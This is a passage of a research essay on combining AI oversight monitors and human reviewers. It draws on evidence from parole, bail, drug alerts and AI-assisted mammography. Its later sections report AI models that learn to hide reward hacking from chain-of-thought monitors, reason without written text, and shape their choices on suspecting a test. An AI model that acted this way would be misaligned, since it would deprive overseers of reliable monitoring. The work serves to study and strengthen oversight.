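The strongest evidence for prevention comes from parole in Georgia. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied 8,352 people whose scores lay next to a cutoff between supervision levels. People whom officers moved to a higher level were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years than similar people whose officers followed the score. Moving people to a lower level made no significant difference.

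But officers chose whom to move up, and they may have chosen people who would have reoffended less anyway. The people they moved up had fewer past arrests for drug and property crimes, and although the researchers adjusted for criminal history, other differences could remain. Assamidanov and Powell argue that any such bias should make the benefit look smaller than it is, because officers pick people they consider dangerous. That assumes officers are right about who is dangerous, which is the point in dispute. The study still leaves prevention as a real possibility, which is a good reason not to count every arrest-free override as a mistake.

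### People who do add information

Some people do improve on a score, and two studies help to show when. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a score of 1 to 20, which draws on government records, to help decide which calls to investigate. For more than a year, a software fault gave the score some wrong inputs, often zeros, and nobody told the staff. The researchers later worked out what each score should have been.

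The staff partly made up for the fault. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The highest-risk calls carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop such a call. They investigated 66% of all calls with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake.

Like the observer in Meehl's example, these workers had facts that the score was missing. They could still open the correct records, and they had learned to do the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff trained after its introduction might do worse. The correction was also incomplete, since staff still investigated more than half of the mistakenly labelled calls. Above all, the study tested whether people could notice a *miscalculated* score, and moving closer to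 the correct score doesn't show that they could have beaten it.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large US city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They defined misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

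A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one just because the strict judge releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Comparing monitors at the same number of alarms follows the same principle.

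The researchers also didn't know what detained people would have done if released. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the change in misconduct from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given score had been released.

On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

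The better and weaker judges had similar experience and overrode the algorithm about equally often, for similar defendants. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on things like an out-of-state address, and they became harsher towards low-risk defendants after seeing an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime.

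Letting only the good judges override the algorithm requires knowing who they are. With about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but they couldn't reliably identify which ones did. A company with a handful of reviewers and very few real harms will find this even harder, and a reviewer's experience or override rate won't be enough to tell. The company would need to test each reviewer on a large number of planted cases.

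### A reviewer who dismisses an alarm

A reviewer can dismiss an alarm without overruling the score. In the running example, only 4.2% of the alarms that come from the CoT monitor alone are real. If the operator's policy is to pause any task with more than a 5% chance of harm, a reviewer who finds nothing suspicious in a task flagged only by that monitor follows the score by letting it continue.

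When both monitors fire, however, 48% of the tasks are harmful. To bring the chance of harm below 5%, the reviewer needs evidence that is about 18 times as common in harmless tasks as in harmful ones. An access record showing that the user had approved the login might be strong enough. A sensible-sounding explanation in the agent's reasoning probably isn't, because agents can write one for harmful tasks too.

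Like many of the officers' reasons, the explanation also repeats information already included in the score, because the CoT monitor has evaluated the same reasoning. If the probe raised the combined score despite innocent-looking text, a reviewer who rereads that text and dismisses the alarm is counting the text twice and ignoring the probe's evidence.

Developers could ask reviewers who dismiss a high score to name a fact that the monitors didn't have. This would still allow overrides in the broken-leg cases and make double-counting visible. Banning overrides would probably backfire. Cohen and colleagues warn that officers who can't override a score may enter false information to get the level they want, and recommend allowing overrides but using them sparingly. Reviewers who can't dismiss alarms might similarly press for a higher threshold, which would affect every task.

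### A weak monitor with a veto

A pipeline's rules can make the same mistake by letting a weak monitor cancel a stronger one's alarms, which is equivalent to the "both" rule. In the running example, giving the probe this veto would spare the reviewer 23 false alarms for each catch lost. The veto could look successful at first because reviewers would immediately see the shorter queue but might never learn about the lost catches.

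The problem is how the veto uses the probe's score. With the bell curves used earlier, a weighted sum of the two scores would catch 44 harmful tasks, compared with 28 under the veto, for the same 30 false alarms. In the sum, a low probe score makes an alarm less likely but can't prevent one when the CoT monitor's score is very high.

A veto makes sense for a "broken-leg" signal, a fact that the score missed and that settles the case. Suppose an alarm flags an agent's login to a server as unapproved, and an automatic check finds that an administrator approved the server an hour earlier. The check can safely cancel that alarm, even if it can't detect any other kind of harm. It shouldn't cancel a second alarm about what the agent did after logging in.

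The opposite rule, in which one feature sends a task straight to the highest level, can cause the same problem as the blanket sex-offence override. If every task that touches a password goes to the top of the queue, reviewers can no longer tell which of those tasks the other monitors scored as most suspicious. A developer who wants a person to see all of them can require a review and still use the original scores to order the queue.

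### Where reviewers differ from probation officers

De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish tasks that require predicting the future from tasks whose answer a person could in principle find. A probation officer predicts what someone will do over the next two years, which nobody could do perfectly. A reviewer often judges something that has already happened and can open the log to see which files the agent copied. Reviewers should therefore be able to add more to a score than officers do if they have enough time and access to the evidence, but a reviewer with thirty seconds and a summary loses most of this advantage.

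AI monitors may also deserve less deference than the risk scores in these studies. Researchers had checked the federal score against later arrests of many thousands of people. A developer may have only a few dozen harmful examples to test a monitor on, many of them planted, and agents gain new tools and abilities much faster than human behaviour changes. Situations new to the monitor and faults like the one in Allegheny County should therefore be more common. The override studies show the danger of overruling a score that works, so they apply to a monitor only to the extent that its developer has shown it works on current traffic.

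Officers and reviewers also face different pressures. Officers mostly raised the risk level, which has few downsides for them and protects them from blame. A reviewer with a long queue and colleagues waiting for an agent to finish has more reason to lower it. Research on risk scores offers little evidence about downward overrides, apart from the 144 cases in Guay and Parent's study and the judges who released people against the algorithm's advice. Doctors who dismiss computer alerts all day are in a position more like the reviewer's.

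## What more alarms do to attention in hospitals and screening programmes

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's record. If it finds a possible problem, such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs, it shows an alert that the doctor can usually override. Hospitals have used these systems for decades, so there is good evidence on how people respond to alarms that are mostly unhelpful.

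### Drug alerts

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, counted 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million drug orders. Inpatient orders produced more than three alerts per drug. Staff overrode 95% of the alerts, often without recording a reason. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. Researchers blame much of this overriding on alert fatigue, in which people who have seen too many unimportant alerts stop paying attention to any of them.

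Experts judged between 29% and 100% of alert overrides appropriate, depending on the study. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts for drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. In the running example, a similar share of the CoT monitor's alarms (6.5%) are real.

But doctors don't only ignore the useless alerts. One of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, by Nanji and colleagues, compared types of alert in outpatient care:

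| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, although they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. On these figures, they wrongly dismissed about 6% of allergy alerts and 69% of kidney alerts. Habit could explain this, but doctors may also know more about their patients' allergies than about adjusting doses for weak kidneys.

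"Appropriate" here means experts who read the patient's chart accepted the doctor's reason for overriding the alert, such as a plan to monitor the patient. It doesn't mean the patient was unharmed. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries from drugs.

### Removing low-value alerts

If unimportant alerts make doctors ignore important ones, showing fewer unimportant alerts should help. In 2009 Paterno and colleagues compared two American teaching hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. The first interrupted the doctor for every interaction. The second showed the least serious ones without interrupting and blocked the order for the most serious ones. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderately serious alerts at the second hospital and 10% at the first. They accepted all of the most serious alerts at the second hospital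 and 34% at the first, but this difference is weak evidence about attention because the second hospital didn't let doctors override those alerts.

Shah and colleagues (2006) studied clinics where only the more serious alerts, about 29% of the total, interrupted clinicians. Clinicians accepted 67% of these, far more than in most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. Neither study was a randomised experiment, and accepting more alerts doesn't guarantee fewer injuries. Still, both suggest that hospitals can regain some of clinicians' attention to alerts by interrupting them less often.

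Deciding which alerts to remove is harder. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with types that doctors usually override for good reason, including allergy alerts. But in the table above, doctors accepted 23% of allergy alerts and were wrong to override another 6%. A hospital that switched off all its allergy alerts would lose these useful ones, so it would do better to find out which drugs or patient records cause the false alarms.

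### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguishes two kinds of trust in an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is carrying on without checking when it is silent. A reviewer who dismisses a real alarm without reading the transcript complies too little, and one who approves a dangerous task because no monitor flagged it relies too much.

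People tend to respond more often to alarms that are right more often. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss and colleagues, about nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, responding to about a quarter of alarms when a quarter were real. This is a poor strategy if missing a real alarm does serious harm. In the running example, a reviewer who did this, choosing alarms at random, would open 6.5% of the CoT monitor's alarms and catch about 5 of the 70 harmful tasks among them. If the probe's alarms joined the same queue, only 2% of alarms would be real, and the reviewer would catch about 2 of the 82 harmful tasks in the queue.

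Reviewers can look for clues in the transcript, so they should do better than this. But even a modest loss of attention can cancel the benefit of an added monitor. If reviewers recognise a share r₁ of the 70 flagged harmful tasks without the probe and a share r₂ of the 82 with it, the probe increases the number caught only if:

82 × r₂ > 70 × r₁

This means r₂ must be at least 85% of r₁. If reviewers recognised 90% of flagged harmful tasks before, they would have to recognise at least 77% afterwards, while handling nearly four times as many alarms.

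False alarms can also affect what people do when the alarm is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave people a tracking task and a set of gauges to monitor with an imperfect automatic aid. Frequent misses mainly reduced reliance on the aid, so people checked the gauges more themselves. Frequent false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more.

That extra checking is useful if the monitor misses a lot, but people may not know how much it misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. It missed two-thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians hadn't recognised how poor it was because each of them saw its alerts one patient at a time. The readers in the mammography experiment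 described earlier, who found far fewer of the cancers that an AI tool had missed, also had no way of knowing when the tool had wrongly flagged nothing.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up sooner when tools were rare, since "nothing there" was almost always the right answer.

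Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected that many of these misses were slips. People in the habit of pressing the "no" key sometimes pressed it before they could stop themselves, and letting them correct their last answer removed most of the effect in the experiment. But radiologists, who don't work by pressing a key every second or two, show a similar effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

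A weak monitor makes real cases a smaller share of the review queue. A rough interpolation between Wolfe's results suggests that reviewers would recognise about 81% of flagged harmful tasks without the probe, when 6.5% of alarms are real, and about 74% with it, when 2% are. They would catch 57 harmful tasks without the probe and 61 with it, so the probe's 12 extra detections would lead to about 4 extra catches. This estimate assumes that reading transcripts is like searching images, and it leaves out fatigue from the longer queue.

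Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. Planted harmful tasks could therefore keep reviewers alert as well as show them their mistakes.

### Computer-aided mammography in the United States

Breast screening is the largest test of adding a detector to competent readers. Radiologists read screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays of women without symptoms, and decide which women to recall for more tests. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on the image. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for using CAD. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy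 of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

Fenton and colleagues (2007) published the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice. They examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during the study, with these results:

| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that led to a recall (detection rate) | 80.4% | 84.0% |
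| Healthy cases correctly cleared (specificity) | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Mammograms leading to a recall | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The increases in recalls and biopsies were statistically significant, but the increases in detection were not. The software produced about 2,000 false marks for each real cancer it marked. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports the researchers' estimate of 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each additional cancer found with CAD.

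The harm looked smaller in later data. NEJM Clinician summarises a follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms, in which adopting CAD raised recalls only from 8.4% to 8.9%. The detection rate (sensitivity) didn't change. Radiologists may have learned to discount the software's marks, which would reduce false alarms but also make the software of little use.

Lehman and colleagues studied a later period, 2003 to 2009, and included only digital mammograms, which were gradually replacing film. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. With CAD, they found slightly more in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so.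 Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change the results, so inexperience doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

The most worrying result came from 107 radiologists who used CAD for only some readings. They detected 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis and the radiologists often read the two sets of images at different sites. One possible cause is that the radiologists relied too much on CAD. In an earlier experiment by Taplin and colleagues, radiologists were less likely to report certain visible growths if CAD hadn't marked them. However, another large experiment found that CAD's marks had no effect on radiologists.

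Smaller studies had given more hopeful results. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancers had been missed or invisible at screening. CAD raised detection from 32% to 42% and false recalls from 17% to 24%. That looks like a fair exchange when a quarter of the women have cancer, but in ordinary screening, with about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, the same changes would mean about 140 extra false recalls for each extra cancer found, close to the estimate from Fenton's study. The laboratory result is therefore compatible with the disappointing result in practice, and the two differ mostly because of the base rate.

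At least one study of real screening had a positive result. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that Gromet's group found CAD improved detection by single readers and increased recalls only slightly.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

A more recent trial used much stronger software and changed how radiologists divided their work. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI.

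In the AI group of the study reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or above. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to turn on the marks only after reading the image themselves.

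The researchers showed the scores to create what they call "a beneficial bias". Radiologists who knew that cancer was more common among high-scoring images would look harder at those and be less likely to recall healthy women with low scores. The trial therefore used the effect of rare targets deliberately, by telling radiologists which images were more likely to show cancer.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the final results in January 2026. They include interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Together with the earlier results, they show:

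| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Mammogram readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false recalls. The trial met its goal of showing that the rate of interval cancers was not more than 20% higher with AI. The rate was lower with AI, but this could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

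The benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in detection. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might therefore have stayed hidden for longer than two years. Finding them early could save lives or lead to treatment for some cancers that would never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and the lowest-grade in-situ cancers didn't increase, which is encouraging. But the trial didn't measure deaths or unnecessary treatment.

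The radiologists also dismissed many of the software's alarms. Hernström and colleagues told them to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was obviously false, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women. Most of the radiologists had more than five years of experience and read over 5,000 screening mammograms a year. Less practised reviewers might have recalled many more healthy women or followed the software's mistakes.

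### Accuracy or place in the workflow

MASAI changed the software and the workflow at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. Other trials provide some clues.

An English trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), compared one radiologist using older CAD software with two radiologists working without it, mostly on the same women's mammograms. The single reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers, and the pair found 199. CAD led to about 5 more recalls per 1,000 women but replaced one of the two readers. In American practice, it was usually added to a single reader and didn't reduce anyone's work.

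Radiologists in the English trial also recalled fewer women, under 4%, while those in Fenton's study recalled about 10% even before CAD. A reader who already recalls many women leaves fewer cancers for software to find, so the same detector could be useful in one country and nearly useless in the other. This is one possible explanation, but neither study tested it.

Gains from newer software have varied by place. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist with AI found 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists without it. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain could come from its software or from giving radiologists the scores and marks while they read. AuntMinnie reports that replacing one radiologist with AI also reduced false alarms in the Swedish study. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after AI was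 introduced in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. That comparison wasn't randomised, so other changes could have contributed.

Better software doesn't necessarily find more of the cancers that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography system. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But both versions gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers, the ones screening had missed. The paper suggests that accuracy may be approaching a limit, in which case the main thing left to improve would be how software and radiologists work together.

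MASAI's workflow reduced radiologists' work, but it probably needed accurate software to do so. In the 2003 experiment with 19 radiologists, CAD marked 82% of the cases without cancer. A hospital couldn't use those marks to decide which images need only one reader, because most images would still need two. To separate the effect of the software from that of the workflow, researchers would have to try the same software in several workflows. England has started a trial of one such workflow, testing whether AI can replace the second reader. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes plans to enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites.

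### How an added layer can weaken the others

MASAI reduced the number of human readings. More often, an organisation adds a layer of protection and keeps all the existing ones. In *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that this can make a system less safe. Many Americans wanted more guards at nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might reduce security.

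First, the new layer can itself cause a failure. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of secretly working for the attackers, a team of 50 has about a 5% chance of including at least one who does. In 1966 a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the reactor's core melted. A weak monitor can damage a pipeline less dramatically by filling a shared review queue. In the running example, adding the probe's alarms would make the queue 3.8 times as long, so a correct alarm from the CoT monitor could wait nearly four times as long for a reviewer.

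Second, people may make less effort when they think someone else will catch the problem, which Sagan calls social shirking. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 80% of harmful tasks. Two reviewers who work just as hard and make independent mistakes would together catch 96%. But if each relaxes and catches only 55%, together they would catch about 80%, the same as one reviewer working alone.

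Third, people who feel safer may take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation. In the running example, adding the probe cuts unflagged harmful tasks from 30 to 18. If the developer then gives agents more access and harmful tasks rise by two-thirds, 30 would again go unflagged.

Sagan's argument shows what could happen but doesn't establish how often it does. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a simple security system on a computer, based on the three ideas. In the simulation, failures caused by the guards could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation didn't cause the system to backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how guards behave, so they can't show that real guards behave that way.

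Other experts disagreed about how widely the argument applies. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) thought it applied to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task, because people affect one another's performance in ways that spare machine parts don't. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) replied that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security, and favoured an approach based on risk assessment.

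### When a second check works

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before giving it to a patient. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, 3,563 of which required a double-check. The second nurse checked independently in only 1% of those cases. In about 93%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by saying what the dose should be. Required double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower, though nurses who volunteer for an extra check may be more careful in other ways.

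These results are evidence against double-checking as it is usually done, but too few of the checks were independent to show that independent checks fail. Mammography provides better evidence. In several studies cited in *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, a second radiologist raised the number of cancers found by 4% to 14%. A meta-analysis found a 10% gain, and at least 12 European countries had made double reading standard practice.

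Software can also provide an independent check. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so the AI couldn't influence their first readings. Every case with a high enough AI score then went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The two radiologists and the AI together did better than two radiologists alone.

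Hiding the first answer matters whether it comes from a person or a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, believing it came from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. An AI developer who assigns two reviewers to an alarm should therefore hide each one's verdict from the other until both have decided.

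A weak monitor could reduce the work of double review by helping choose which alarms get a second independent reviewer. In the running example, sending all 1,069 of the CoT monitor's alarms to two reviewers would take 2,138 reviews. If only the 58 alarms that the probe also raised got a second reviewer, the total would be 1,127, or 47% fewer. Those 58 alarms include 28 of the 70 harmful tasks that the CoT monitor flags. The pipeline would miss the 12 harmful tasks that only the probe catches, but reviewers would avoid the probe's nearly 3,000 extra false alarms.

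## How a monitor's value changes after it is installed

In the running example, the probe adds 12 catches to the CoT monitor's 70. The figure of 12 holds for one version of the model, one mix of tasks and one set of other monitors. If the developer improves the CoT monitor so that it misses 20 harmful tasks instead of 30, the probe adds only about 8, even though the probe hasn't changed. Updates to the monitored model, new kinds of task, and training can also change this number, often without any sign.

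### Probes that go stale

A probe's weights define a combination of activations that rises when a task is harmful. If further training changes what those activations represent, the old weights define the wrong combination.

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Suppose an update turns the direction that separates harmful tasks from harmless ones by some angle. If the scores still follow the bell curves used earlier, with the same spread in every direction, the gap between the two groups shrinks:

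new gap = old gap × cos(angle)

An update might also leave the direction alone but move every score up or down. With the probe's threshold unchanged, the results would be:

| Effect of the update | Harmful tasks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 2,997 |
| Direction turns by 30° | 32 | 2,997 |
| Direction turns by 60° | 14 | 2,997 |
| Every score falls by one standard deviation | 11 | 198 |

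After a 60° turn, the probe catches about a third as many tasks as before but raises nearly as many alarms, so the developer can't detect the drop from the length of the review queue. Only about 4 of the 14 catches would be tasks that the CoT monitor missed. A turned direction requires a new probe, but the problem in the last row is easier to repair. There, the probe still ranks tasks as well as before, and the developer can recover the 40 catches by resetting the threshold on fresh harmless cases.

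If the developer replaces the model with one trained from scratch, the old probe's weights no longer work. The labelled transcripts are still useful, because the developer can run them through the new model and train a new probe on the resulting activations. Oldfield's team lost little accuracy when it replayed conversations in a similar way, though it used the same model that had produced them. A text monitor avoids this problem, since an updated model still writes in ordinary language.

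### A different mix of tasks

A monitor's error rates are averages over the tasks it checks, so they change when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the CoT monitor's false-alarm rate is 0.5% on short tasks and 3% on long ones, and four-fifths of tasks are short. The overall rate is 1%, as in the running example. If users start giving the agent more long tasks, until four-fifths are long, the rate rises to 2.5% and the monitor raises about 2,500 false alarms instead of 999. A similar shift may also have made Gao's thresholds inaccurate.

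The detection rate can change for the same reason, as it did when Kramár's team tested its older probes on long prompts after training them on short ones.

A monitor can also lose value because the agents have improved. If a safer model cuts the number of harmful tasks from 100 to 20, the probe's new catches fall from 12 to 2 or 3, even though it is as accurate as before. Its false alarms stay the same, so the number of extra false alarms per new catch rises from about 250 to more than 1,200.

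### Training against the monitor's score

Developers train many models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. A developer could include a monitor's score in that reward, so that looking suspicious lowers the model's reward. The model can then earn more by misbehaving less or by leaving fewer signs of misbehaviour, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

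Google measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% rarer, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

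If we treat the 26% as a rise in the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A monitor that relied on those mentions would have shown a 10% improvement while hacking got worse. This result comes from one small run, and the size of the effect could be very different elsewhere.

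This kind of training can also happen by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded some models' reasoning during RL, investigated, and concluded that substantial effects on monitorability were unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused.

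Developers may be able to undo some of the damage, but they have to notice it first. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage uses no monitor, so it doesn't create a new score for the model to satisfy. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

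### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that CoT monitorability might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* provided encouraging evidence in March 2026. It tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their own reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. Across more than 13,000 tasks, the models' success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

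Larger models had somewhat more control over their chain of thought (CoT), but longer reasoning and RL both reduced it. RL cut one small open model's score by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk to CoT monitoring at the time. It also said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low, and proposed repeating the test on new models as an early warning.

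The warning came within the year, in OpenAI results quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. For reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. These figures cover only one range of lengths, so they aren't directly comparable with the March range, but the jump between models is large. The March tests had also missed at least one exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cheng reports that it has more control than any current model, which nobody knew when it came out because the test didn't exist yet.

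Models have also become better at solving problems without writing any reasoning. AISI measures this by how long a strong student in mathematics competitions would need for the hardest problems a model can solve that way. The time was about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and at most about 6 for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings. AISI had earlier estimated 30 minutes for Astra, but cautioned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate test with a wider range of tasks, put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had previously forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

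This weakens the argument that models need written reasoning as working memory on hard tasks. If a model can do a harmful task in its activations, it no longer has to write out a plan.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI, tracked a model's ability to control its reasoning text and its ability to solve problems without that text. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some changes to model architecture also increased this ability. RL and training on text generated by other models could increase control over the reasoning text. OpenAI concludes that chain-of-thought monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought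 monitorability* (Draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction.

The March result therefore described the models of the time and gave little indication of what later ones would do. Its most encouraging trend, that RL reduces control, came partly from a small model trained on mathematics, and the November study found that RL can also increase control. In May 2026, Jordan Taylor of AISI said, as a personal view, that when AI systems deliberately do bad things, they can usually be caught. But by December, Taylor and colleagues reported that some of the properties behind monitorability were weakening faster than they had expected.

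None of this shows how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. The control tests measure how well models follow explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how common this behaviour is without such instructions.

### Models that suspect a test

A behavioural check on planted test cases is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

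A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave normally. Anthropic's audits looked for the stronger case, in which a model internally believed it was being tested and that belief shaped a concrete choice. Cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

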